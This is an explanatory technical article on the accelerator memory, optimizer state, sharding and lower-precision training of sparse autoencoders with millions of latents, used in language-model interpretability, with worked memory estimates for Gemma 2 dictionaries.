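# Memory and sharding of sparse autoencoders with millions of latents

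## What does training a sparse autoencoder with millions of latents involve?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. Its encoder turns one internal state of the language model into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from the nonzero ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, use SAEs because the nonzero entries often correspond to things a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a code error. Each entry belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent, and the full set of latents is called the dictionary.

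A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has only two layers, but it can have more weights than the model it is trained on. Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, has about 2.6 billion parameters, while an SAE with 2^20 (roughly a million) latents for just one of its layers has 4.8 billion. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes one with 34 million trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. At that size, the SAE and the working data of its training run no longer fit on a single chip, so engineers have to divide them among many.

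### Activations and latents

When a language model processes text, each layer produces an activation vector of D numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). D is typically in the thousands, for example 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 for Gemma 2 9B. Individual coordinates are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things.

Templeton and colleagues start from two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so a concept is present to the extent that the activation vector points that way. The second, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both hold, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and an SAE estimates that set. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*,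 a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that superposition is still unproven in large language models and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even where it is absent. Success with an SAE is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's release of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for a unit of the dictionary and "feature" for a concept that the language model may or may not contain. Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both.

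### Equations and shapes

Take one activation vector x, and let F be the number of latents. The SAE computes

```
a  = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc      (pre-activations)
z  = σ(a)                           (latent activations)
x̂  = W_dec z + b_dec                (reconstruction)
```

where σ is a sparsity rule that sets most entries of a to zero. Training works on a batch of B tokens at once, which gives the following tensors.

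| Tensor | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| X | B × D | activation vectors, one row per token |
| W_enc | F × D | encoder weights, one row per latent |
| b_enc | F | one bias per latent |
| A | B × F | pre-activations |
| Z | B × F, mostly zeros | latent activations |
| W_dec | D × F | decoder weights, one column per latent |
| b_dec | D | a bias shared by all latents |
| X̂ | B × D | reconstructions |

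The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, averaged over the batch:

```
L = (1/B) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²
```

Published versions differ in small ways that don't change the array shapes. Templeton and colleagues do not subtract b_dec before encoding, while Lieberum and colleagues subtract it during training and fold it into b_enc afterwards. Two matrices of F × D numbers each make up practically all of the weights. The number of pre-activations in A is the batch size times the number of latents. With 16 million latents and the batch of 131,072 tokens that Gao and colleagues use for most of their experiments, A has about two trillion entries, and the sparsity rule discards nearly all of them.

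### The sparsity rules

The oldest method for making a sparse autoencoder's activations sparse is ReLU with an L1 penalty. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, and the penalty adds λ Σ z_i to the loss, which pushes the activations z_i down until most are zero. The penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large. Barez and colleagues describe this method as mainly a baseline today.

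*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent i its own learned threshold θ_i, keeps a_i unchanged when it exceeds θ_i, and sets it to zero otherwise. The loss directly penalizes the number of active latents. Since a step function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, training uses an approximate derivative near the threshold, called a straight-through estimator.

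TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations of each token and zeroes the rest. It needs no sparsity penalty, because k fixes the sparsity. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the B × k largest values across a batch of B tokens, so complex tokens can have more active latents than simple ones. On GPT-2 Small, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed global threshold replaces the selection, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

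Researchers have not settled which activation function gives the best dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues got lower reconstruction error from BatchTopK than from JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, but when they put the reconstructions back into the language model, BatchTopK harmed its predictions less only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. Human raters in the Gemma Scope work found little difference in interpretability between JumpReLU and TopK latents. ReLU and JumpReLU treat each latent independently, whereas TopK has to compare all the pre-activations of a token and BatchTopK those of the entire batch, which is harder when the latents are split across devices.

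### One training step

Before training, the language model must run over a large body of text to produce the activations. Lieberum and colleagues save them to disk, shuffle them in buckets of about a million and rescale them so that their mean squared norm is one. Each training step then processes the next batch in the same sequence, shown here for TopK.

1. Encode. Multiply the batch by the encoder matrix and add the biases, which gives the B × F pre-activations.
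2. Select. Find the k largest values in each row. From here on it is enough to keep k positions and k values per token.
3. Decode. For each token, add up its k decoder columns, each weighted by the value of its latent, and add b_dec.
4. Compute the error e = x̂ − x for each token, and from it the loss.
5. Take gradients. The gradient for the decoder column of latent i is (2/B) Σ z_i e, summed over the tokens on which the latent was active. The gradient with respect to z_i itself is (2/B) times the dot product of e with that column; multiplying this by (x − b_dec) and summing over the same tokens gives the gradient for the encoder row.
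6. Update the weights with Adam.

A latent that no token in the batch selects gets zero gradient from the main loss. With k = 32 and 131,072 tokens in the batch, at most 4.2 million different latents can be active, about a quarter of a 16-million-latent dictionary. Gao and colleagues therefore use routines that compute only at the active positions. This leaves the encoder's forward multiplication as the only dense operation and, in theory, reduces arithmetic by a factor of up to six.

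Adam, the optimizer in all of this work, keeps two running averages for every weight w. With g the gradient, the update is

```
m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

where η is the learning rate, and m̂ and v̂ are m and v with a correction for having started at zero. The first moment m smooths the direction of the gradient; the second moment v tracks its typical size, so that weights with small gradients still move. Both must survive from one step to the next, and together they take up twice as many numbers as the weights. Gao and colleagues set β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Lieberum and colleagues set β₁ to 0, which makes m simply the current gradient, with no history in it.

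Gao and colleagues also had to make Adam's ε very small, 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many runs. Averaging over a large batch leaves tiny gradients, so an ordinary ε can dominate the denominator of Adam's update.

Gao and colleagues and the Gemma Scope team both remove the part of each decoder column's gradient that is parallel to the column, and rescale the columns to length one after each step. Gao and colleagues also keep a slowly moving average of all the weights, which requires storing another full copy of them. They trained on 40 billion tokens, which took roughly 300,000 steps. The Gemma Scope team trained its million-latent dictionaries on 16 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, which took nearly four million steps.

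### Dead latents

A latent fires on a token when its value after the sparsity rule is above zero. A latent is dead if it has not fired over a long run of tokens, 10 million in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI work. A latent that has stopped firing gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so the basic training loop does not revive it.

The number of latents counted as dead depends on the cutoff. Barez and colleagues give a firing rate below 0.01% as an example, and say the threshold should be adapted to the case. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, about 12 million latents are alive and fewer than 300 fire on an average token, so the average live latent fires on at most 0.0025% of tokens. With a 0.01% cutoff, a latent with that firing rate would count as dead.

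Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents in test runs without countermeasures, but reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary with two changes. They initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they add an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a gradient again. To compute this loss, they use the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (typically 512) to reconstruct the error left by the live latents. The auxiliary loss is added to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32 and increases compute by about 10%.

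The two projects used different language models and sparsity rules, so their percentages of dead latents are not directly comparable. But with 7% dead, the dictionary of 16 million latents has about 15 million live ones, more than the dictionary twice as wide. A dictionary's width is a better guide to its memory use than to its number of live latents.

### Why researchers want width, and why some doubt it

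The main argument for very wide dictionaries is that rare concepts do not show up in narrow ones. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. Elements mentioned often in the training text nearly always had their own latent, but rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. By that rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion living latents to have an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is about 80 times as many as their largest run produced.

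Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary. When a concept has no latent of its own, the reconstruction may still contain the information, because several broader latents can together identify a place. Their example combines "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". However, anyone who wants to look up that specific concept won't find a single latent for it.

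Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error at the same sparsity, which is a reason to expect the demand to grow. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the resulting model was about as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, though they lacked the compute to train that SAE to convergence.

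Lieberum and colleagues agree that wider dictionaries reconstruct better at equal sparsity, but they doubt that all the extra latents represent new concepts. Some come from feature splitting, where one latent in a narrow dictionary becomes several specialized latents in a wider one. Others may be combinations of existing concepts. A "blue car" latent replaces two active latents, "blue" and "car", with one, so training for sparsity favors it even though it adds no new concept. They say it is unclear whether this helps or hurts practical use.

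Anthropic's larger dictionaries both split existing latents and added new ones. One San Francisco latent at 1 million became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million, while a nearby group of earthquake latents appeared at 4 million with no counterpart at 1 million. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports the same mixture from a direct comparison of dictionaries of different sizes, and concludes that the choice of size is subjective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting to the method itself, arguing that any technique that models activations as sparse sums will break up a hierarchy of concepts, however the language model uses it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) raises a theoretical concern that an SAE can end up with far fewer features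 than latents if some features occupy several dimensions. It leaves open whether this happens in real SAEs.

Reconstruction error can't establish that a wider dictionary is better. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, yet explain nothing. The relation between concept frequency and dictionary width seems to me better evidence, because it concerns whether particular concepts have a latent, and it favors wider dictionaries. However, it doesn't provide an estimate of how many latents are redundant, and these take up as much memory as useful ones.

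### The hardware

SAEs are trained on accelerators, which are either GPUs or TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips). Each accelerator, or device, has its own fast memory, and data must be in that memory when a training step uses it. The device is attached to a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor and larger, slower memory. Batches of activations reach the device over the host-to-device link. This traffic is heavy because each token arrives as a vector of thousands of numbers, whereas a language model in training receives a single integer per token. A separate and usually much faster device-to-device link connects the accelerators.

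SAE training repeatedly uses two operations over that link. In an all-reduce, every device starts with a tensor of the same shape and ends with the sum of all of them. If one device holds (1, 2) and another holds (3, 4), both finish with (4, 6). In an all-gather, every device ends with all the pieces joined together, so the same two devices would both finish with (1, 2, 3, 4). Devices that have computed gradients on different tokens sum those gradients with an all-reduce, and Gao and colleagues use an all-gather to determine which latents belong to the overall top k.

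There are two basic ways to divide the work. In data parallelism, each device holds a full copy of the dictionary and processes part of the batch. In latent sharding, a form of tensor parallelism, each of S shards holds the encoder rows, decoder columns and biases of F/S latents and processes the whole batch using only those latents.

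## How much accelerator memory does one training run need?

During SAE training, an accelerator's memory holds the weights and their accompanying arrays, along with the intermediate values of the current batch. Memory for the weights and their arrays grows with F × D, while memory for the intermediate values grows with B × F. The figures below assume a dictionary on a single device and, unless stated otherwise, fp32, which takes 4 bytes per value. A GiB is 2^30 bytes.

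### The weights and their copies

The encoder and decoder matrices make up practically all of the weights. With D in the thousands, the biases and any JumpReLU thresholds add only a few hundredths of a percent. So

```
number of weights  ≈ 2·F·D
one copy in fp32   ≈ 8·F·D bytes
```

Training with Adam needs four arrays of this size: the weights, their gradient, and the two moments m and v. The same is true of any network when Adam updates every weight. For example, *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists 468 MB of weights, 468 MB of gradients and 936 MB of optimizer state for one fully trained model.

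A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents (2^20) for Gemma 2 2B, where D is 2,304, has 4.83 billion weights. One copy of them takes 18 GiB, and four take 72 GiB. For Gemma 2 9B, where D is 3,584, the same number of latents means 7.52 billion weights, which take 28 GiB per copy and 112 GiB for four. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a write-up by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 79.18 GiB of usable memory in tests on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Four copies of the smaller dictionary's weights would leave 7 GiB for everything else, and four copies of the larger one's would not fit.

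Some training recipes change the number of copies. Gao and colleagues keep a moving average of the weights in all their experiments, which lets them use slightly higher learning rates, and they describe its overhead as low. The average takes little arithmetic, but it is a fifth copy, so it raises 72 GiB to 90 GiB and 112 GiB to 140 GiB. The gradient computation never reads the averaged weights, so a run short of memory could in principle keep them on the host, though this would add traffic over the host-to-device link.

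Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope with β₁ = 0. The first moment m is then just the current gradient, so a program written for this case can omit m and hold three parameter-sized arrays instead of four. General-purpose Adam routines usually allocate m regardless of β₁, and Lieberum and colleagues do not say in the training sections of their report whether their code drops it. Gao and colleagues kept β₁ at 0.9 and found no major benefit from tuning either decay rate. This suggests the choice is not critical for quality, though they do not list the values they tried.

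| Language model | D | Weights of a 2^20-latent dictionary | One copy | Three copies (β₁ = 0, no m) | Four copies | Five copies (with weight average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 4.83 billion | 18 GiB | 54 GiB | 72 GiB | 90 GiB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 7.52 billion | 28 GiB | 84 GiB | 112 GiB | 140 GiB |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 9.66 billion | 36 GiB | 108 GiB | 144 GiB | 180 GiB |

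The last row is hypothetical, since the widest Gemma Scope dictionary for the 27B model has 131,072 latents.

### Dictionary size against model size

A million-latent dictionary can have more or fewer weights than its language model, depending on the model. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives parameter counts that add up to 2.61 billion for the 2B model, 9.24 billion for the 9B and 27.2 billion for the 27B. A dictionary with 2^20 latents therefore has 1.85 times as many weights as the 2B model, 0.81 times as many as the 9B and 0.35 times as many as the 27B.

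The ratio falls because a dictionary's weights grow in proportion to D, while a language model's grow roughly with the number of layers times D². A dictionary has more weights than the model above about 570,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1.3 million for the 9B and 3 million for the 27B. These thresholds are for a dictionary trained on a single layer. Training one on every layer multiplies the total dictionary weights by the number of layers.

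During training, the dictionary takes much more memory than the language model. The language model only has to run, which takes one copy of its weights, usually at 2 bytes per weight. For Gemma 2 2B, that copy takes 4.9 GiB, while the four copies of the dictionary take 72 GiB. The 9B model has more parameters than its dictionary, but it still takes only 17 GiB, compared with 112 GiB for the dictionary's four copies.

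### The pre-activations

Each of the B × F pre-activations takes 4 bytes in fp32:

```
pre-activations in fp32 = 4·B·F bytes
```

With 4,096 tokens and 1,048,576 latents, the latent activations take 16 GiB in 32-bit precision. For Gemma 2 2B, the encoder weights take 9 GiB. The input batch takes only 36 MiB because it has 2,304 numbers per token, compared with about a million after encoding.

With OpenAI's batch of 131,072 tokens and 16,777,216 latents, the pre-activations take 8 TiB, more than the memory of 100 H100s. This is one reason a dictionary of that size needs many devices, and OpenAI used 512 shards. The weight memory of OpenAI's largest dictionary is unknown because OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, but the pre-activation memory does not depend on that width.

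Each latent takes 8D bytes in every copy of the weights and 4B bytes in every array of pre-activations. One array of pre-activations is therefore as large as one copy of the weights when B = 2D, and as large as all four copies together when B = 8D. For Gemma 2 2B, these batch sizes are 4,608 and 18,432 tokens. With a batch of 131,072 tokens, one array of pre-activations takes more memory than all four copies for any model with D below 16,384.

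A straightforward program also creates several arrays of this shape. Software that differentiates automatically keeps intermediate results from the forward pass because the backward pass may need them. For a TopK dictionary written with ordinary matrix operations, the list includes:

- the pre-activations A;
- the latent activations Z, stored in full although almost all entries are zero;
- the gradient of the loss with respect to Z;
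- the gradient with respect to A.

At 4,096 tokens and a million latents, these four arrays take 64 GiB. A ReLU before the selection, a rescaling of the latents, or a mask marking the selected positions can each add another array.

A simple encoder has to store only the first of these arrays, and it can discard that one once the selection is done. The decoder needs only the k selected positions and values per token from the encoder. For k = 100 and 4,096 tokens, these take about 3 MiB, with 4 bytes for each position and each value.

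Gao and colleagues wrote two kernels (low-level routines) that exploit the sparsity of the latents. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and they use it for the reconstruction and for the gradients of both weight matrices. The other computes the product of two dense matrices only at chosen positions, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the k active latents without forming the other F − k values. To get the gradient for the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input, they sum the pre-activation gradients over the batch before multiplying by the encoder weights. They report that even with these savings, the pre-activations still take up much of the memory.

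### Checking the arithmetic against a measurement

Let c be the number of weight copies and n the number of B × F arrays that exist when memory use peaks. The two parts then add up to

```
peak memory in fp32 ≈ 4·F·(2·c·D + n·B) bytes
```

The optimizer determines c, but n depends on the software and must be measured. chanind-goodfire trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in steps of 4,096 tokens, on one H100. With 262,144 latents in fp32, memory peaked at 49.57 GiB. One copy of the weights is 4.5 GiB, so the four copies take 18 GiB, a little over a third of the peak. The remaining 31.6 GiB is almost eight times the size of one array of pre-activations (4 GiB).

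Eight B × F arrays is plausible for this recipe because BatchTopK (with k = 100), rescaling activations by the length of each decoder column, and the auxiliary loss for dead latents can each leave full-size intermediates in memory. The count is also approximate because the peak may have come before the program allocated its gradient buffers. In that case, only three copies of the weights were present and the number of arrays is closer to nine.

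Because n = 8 was fitted to this one measurement, their agreement is not evidence that n = 8 is right. The same write-up reports runs with weights in bf16 (2 bytes per value) and moments in int8 (1 byte). These runs provide a test if we assume the gradient and the intermediates also take 2 bytes per value.

| Latents | Formats | Weights, gradient and moments | Eight B × F arrays | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
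|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | fp32 throughout | 18.0 GiB | 32.0 GiB | 50.0 GiB | 49.57 GiB |
| 262,144 | bf16, int8 moments | 6.8 GiB | 16.0 GiB | 22.8 GiB | 22.46 GiB |
| 524,288 | bf16, int8 moments | 13.6 GiB | 32.0 GiB | 45.6 GiB | 44.63 GiB |
| 786,432 | bf16, int8 moments | 20.4 GiB | 48.0 GiB | 68.4 GiB | 66.80 GiB |

The predictions for the three low-precision runs are 1% to 3% too high. Peak memory rises by the same 22.17 GiB for each additional 262,144 latents, as it should if every large array has F as one of its dimensions. Because all four runs use the same code, they confirm how memory scales but provide little evidence about n in other programs. A program with kernels like OpenAI's should have a much smaller n.

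By the same scaling, fp32 training with this code would fill an H100 at roughly 420,000 latents. Without the intermediates, the four weight copies would fit up to about 1.15 million latents.

### Splitting the batch into smaller pieces

A program can cut the batch into pieces, run each through the SAE in turn, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end. Memory holds only one piece's intermediate values at a time, so B in the memory formula becomes the size of the piece. The four weight copies still take the same amount of memory.

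In the fp32 run above, processing the batch in pieces of 512 tokens instead of all 4,096 at once would cut the intermediates from about 32 GiB to 4 GiB and the total from 50 GiB to 22 GiB. For a million latents, the formula gives 200 GiB with the full batch and 76 GiB with pieces of 128 tokens. The 76 GiB total is just under an H100's nominal memory, but any additional buffer could use up the difference. Smaller pieces can't bring the total below the 72 GiB that the weights, gradient and moments occupy.

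The open-source library sparsify, from the research group EleutherAI, can split each minibatch before the encoder to save memory. The example command in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* trains dictionaries on Llama 3 8B. It accumulates gradients over eight minibatches and splits each minibatch in two, which halves each B × F array.

Splitting a batch into pieces does not change the gradient for TopK or JumpReLU, apart from rounding, because both select each token's latents independently of other tokens. BatchTopK selects latents by comparing values across tokens. If the b × k largest values are chosen separately within each piece of b tokens, a piece full of complex tokens can no longer use more latents than a piece full of simple ones, and the result differs from that of the undivided batch. To preserve the rule, a program has to collect candidates from all the pieces and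 find the common cutoff before computing gradients. A program can also divide the work by latents and recompute intermediates block by block, as chanind-goodfire does for the widest runs, which leaves the pool of candidates unchanged.

Splitting the batch slows training because the smaller pieces lose some of the efficiency of larger batches. Lieberum and colleagues observe that TPUs do more arithmetic per transfer between main memory and the chip's small working memory when batches are larger.

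A run could also use a smaller batch and update the weights more often. The evidence that this harms the dictionary is weak. Gao and colleagues found that, with suitable settings, dictionaries trained to convergence on GPT-2 Small reached about the same loss at different batch sizes. Batch size mattered substantially when they trained to the best loss for a fixed amount of compute. They chose batches of 131,072 tokens for parallelism, since larger batches reduce the relative overhead of coordinating many devices. That reason doesn't apply on a single device, which helps explain why earlier work could use 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

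### Gradient rows that are zero

The reconstruction loss gives no gradient to latents that do not fire, so most gradient rows are zero when the batch is small. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, at most 131,072 latents can fire, or 12.5% of a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents. The true number is lower because common latents fire on many tokens.

A program could therefore store gradients only for the latents that fired, which in this example would take at most 2.25 GiB instead of 18 GiB. Splitting the batch makes each piece's gradient sparser (at most 1.6% of latents for 512 tokens), but the saving depends on the size of the whole batch because the summed gradient covers every latent that fired in any piece. With k = 100, the full-batch limit rises to 39% of latents and 7 GiB.

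The benefit is smaller in common recipes because the auxiliary loss for dead latents sends gradients to latents that did not fire, and because Adam's moments, which have to be kept for those latents too, still need their full 36 GiB.

The moments also make it harder to skip silent latents in the update. With β₁ = 0.9, a latent that fired once keeps moving for dozens of steps as its first moment decays, so skipping its row while it is silent changes the training run. With β₁ = 0, as in Gemma Scope, a zero gradient gives a zero update, so the problem largely goes away. The second moment of a latent that has been silent for t steps is multiplied by exactly β₂^t, and a program can apply that factor the next time the latent fires. This requires storing only the step at which each latent was last updated, which takes 4 MiB for a million latents.

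This would allow a larger saving than the gradient alone. Every step uses all the encoder's rows, but the decoder columns and second moments of silent latents could stay in host memory until needed. For the million-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the decoder and all second moments take up 27 GiB. It is unclear whether the host-to-device link would be fast enough, because the program would have to fetch and write back the rows of every latent that fired. None of the large SAE projects described so far reports training this way.

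The closest published methods were developed for other kinds of training. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) is about training language models in which most weights are zero. Many programs for such models use a mask to switch weights off but still allocate full-size optimizer state, so they save little memory. The paper's method stores gradients and both of Adam's moments only for the nonzero weights, along with each one's position and step count, so optimizer memory is proportional to the number of nonzero weights. The method does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, because the latents that fire change with every batch, while a sparse language model's set of nonzero weights changes slowly.

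*SAE++* (2026) trains a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first, and applies the second one's loss only to columns whose latents fired in the current batch. This reduces computation, but the excluded columns and their optimizer state remain in memory.

### Dictionaries with fewer weights

The oldest way to reduce weight memory is to tie the two matrices, making the decoder the transpose of the encoder. *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) notes that this halves the number of parameters. Every copy of the weights also halves, so weight memory for the million-latent Gemma 2 2B dictionary falls from 72 GiB to 36 GiB. The pre-activations still take 16 GiB per array.

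Recent large projects have not tied the encoder and decoder weights to save this memory. Gao et al. and Lieberum et al. both initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, then train the two separately. The argument for separate matrices is that a decoder column is the direction a latent adds to the reconstruction, whereas the encoder row has to detect when that direction is present. If several concepts have overlapping directions, the best detector for one of them will tilt away from the others and won't match its decoder column. Neither project reports how much quality a tied dictionary would lose at a million latents, so it is hard to say whether halving the weight memory would be worth it.

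*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) describes dictionaries that tie the encoder and decoder weights and restrict each latent to d coordinates of the activation vector, chosen at random before training. With F latents and an activation vector of length D, a dictionary learns d × F values instead of 2 × D × F, where d is much smaller than D. Mendoza-Smith tested up to 16,384 latents on four small language models and measured how much of the language model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, on a scale from 0 (activation replaced with zeros) to 1 (activation left unchanged).

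| Model and layer | Coordinates per latent (d) | Reduction in decoder values | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 7 | 293× | 0.828 |
| | 102 | 20× | 0.919 |
| | all 2,048, untied | 1× | 0.983 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 7 | 293× | 0.608 |
| | 102 | 20× | 0.758 |
| | all 2,048, untied | 1× | 0.958 |

The loss is large, especially on Llama. The method also does worse at equal parameter count, which is a more serious problem. On Llama, an ordinary dictionary with 240 latents recovered 0.767, while a sparse one with 16,384 latents and the same number of decoder values (d = 30) recovered 0.707. Mendoza-Smith attributes most of that gap to the encoder. A procedure that picks latents one at a time brought the two within 0.007 of each other, but it processes about 13,000 tokens per second on one GPU, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder.

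The savings in these experiments are in storage, and the experiments did not measure reductions in training memory. If a program kept only the d × F learned values and their optimizer state, a million latents with d = 200 would need about 0.8 GiB per copy. The pre-activations would then take up nearly all the memory. The runs were also short, with 200,000 training tokens in the main setting compared with billions for Gemma Scope, so the method's behavior at a million latents is unknown.

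*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which shrinks only the encoder. KronSAE divides the latents into h groups called heads. For each head, the encoder computes two short lists of numbers, one of length m and one of length n. Each pair of entries, one from each list, defines a latent, whose value is the square root of their product if both are positive and zero otherwise. The encoder therefore needs h × (m + n) rows to produce h × m × n latents. With m = n = 4, each head uses eight rows to produce sixteen latents, which halves the size of the encoder. With m = n = 8, the encoder shrinks by a factor of four.

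Kurochkin and colleagues cut the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40% in tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, while the share of variance that the reconstruction explains fell by less than 1%. Nearly all of that arithmetic is the multiplication by the encoder matrix, so the encoder's weights shrink by about the same proportion. Because the decoder keeps its full size, a 40% smaller encoder makes the whole dictionary 20% smaller, which would bring the four copies in the million-latent example from 72 GiB to about 58 GiB. The result also depends on the sparsity rule. With JumpReLU, the factorized encoder explained less variance than the ordinary one at all three sparsity levels tested, for example 0.790 against 0.813 at 32 active latents.

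KronSAE still forms all F latents for each token before it selects the largest, so it does not reduce the B × F term. The Switch SAE, a baseline in the same paper, reduces it by using a small gating network to send each token to one of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and computing pre-activations only for that expert's latents. With the paper's eight experts, the pre-activations for 4,096 tokens and a million latents would drop from 16 GiB to 2 GiB. Training would still need to store the weights, gradient and moments of all eight experts.

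## How far can lower precision and recomputation shrink that memory?

Lower precision shrinks the arrays of a training run by storing each number in fewer bytes. Recomputation saves memory by discarding a step's intermediate values and computing them again when the backward pass needs them. With both, a training step for the million-latent Gemma 2 2B dictionary, which does not fit on an H100 in fp32, peaks at 45.5 GiB. The dictionary's quality hardly changes on standard benchmarks, but it can get much worse on some rare inputs.

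Neighboring fp32 values differ by about one part in ten million. bf16 covers the same range in half the space, but its neighboring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. The integer formats int8 and int4 have 256 and 16 evenly spaced levels, so a program also has to store a scale that gives the size of one level. fp8 is a one-byte floating-point format with a wider range than int8 and coarse, uneven steps. Storing the weights and gradient in bf16 and Adam's two moments in int8 reduces the total for the million-latent dictionary from 72 GiB to 27 GiB.

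### The Goodfire experiment

Most of the evidence on quality comes from the same chanind-goodfire write-up as the memory measurements above. It is a page on Goodfire's sharing site, not a peer-reviewed paper, and Goodfire does not appear to have released a paper or code with it. Judging by the handle, the author appears to be David Chanin. SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists him and Joseph Bloom as the maintainers of SAELens, the open library used for the runs.

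The experiment covers two small language models, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B. Every dictionary in the main comparison has 32,768 latents, uses BatchTopK with k = 100 and trains on 500 million tokens. The eleven recipes differ only in their number formats. Some lower the precision of the weights, some that of the matrix multiplications and some that of Adam's moments.

The write-up is inconsistent about how many runs there were. It reports 72 dictionaries, but eleven recipes, two models and three seeds would give 66. Its appendix lists three seeds for every precision setting, while its main chart marks five of the eleven recipes as single runs.

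### Probing scores barely move

The standard benchmark in the experiment is sparse probing, in which a classifier answers a yes-or-no question about a text using the values of one, two or five latents. There are 113 such tasks. The score is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier given the raw Gemma activations reaches 0.926.

Compared with fp32 throughout, bf16 weights changed the average score by −0.0010 on Gemma and +0.0009 on Qwen. Adding int8 moments changed it by −0.0027 on Gemma and −0.0015 on Qwen. These changes are within noise, since the scores of full-precision runs that differ only in random seed span 0.0056 on Gemma and 0.0040 on Qwen. int4 moments lowered the score by 0.0055 on Gemma and 0.0082 on Qwen, which chanind-goodfire considers real damage because the drop was consistent across tasks.

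The benchmark is too noisy to show that int8 moments do no harm. Two runs with the same configuration differed by 0.0084, three times the measured effect of int8 moments on Gemma. The two dictionaries explained almost exactly the same share of variance, so most of the noise comes from fitting the classifiers. RAVEL, a causal test of whether changing latents changes the intended attribute in the language model's behavior, also showed no detectable difference between fp32 and int8 moments on Gemma.

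### Errors on rare, large activations grow sharply

chanind-goodfire also measured how well each dictionary reconstructs the activations at the start of a sequence. These are much larger than ordinary ones, with 13.7 times the typical length on Gemma and 54.8 times on Qwen. The runs left these positions out of training. The table gives the reconstruction error on Gemma's sequence-start tokens relative to the fp32 dictionary.

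| Recipe | Relative error | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 throughout | 1.00× | 3 |
| fp8 multiplication, one scale per tensor | 0.98× | 1 |
| bf16 weights, fp32 moments | 0.99× | 1 |
| fp8 multiplication, one scale per row | 1.03× | 1 |
| fp8 multiplication per row, higher-precision gradient | 1.05× | 1 |
| bf16 weights, bf16 moments | 1.22× | 1 |
| bf16 weights, int8 moments, stochastic rounding | 2.10× | 3 |
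| bf16 weights, int8 moments | 23.46× | 3 |
| bf16 weights, int4 moments | 24.41× | 3 |
| fp8 multiplication per row, int8 moments | 30.91× | 3 |
| bf16 weights, fp8 moments | 65.68× | 3 |

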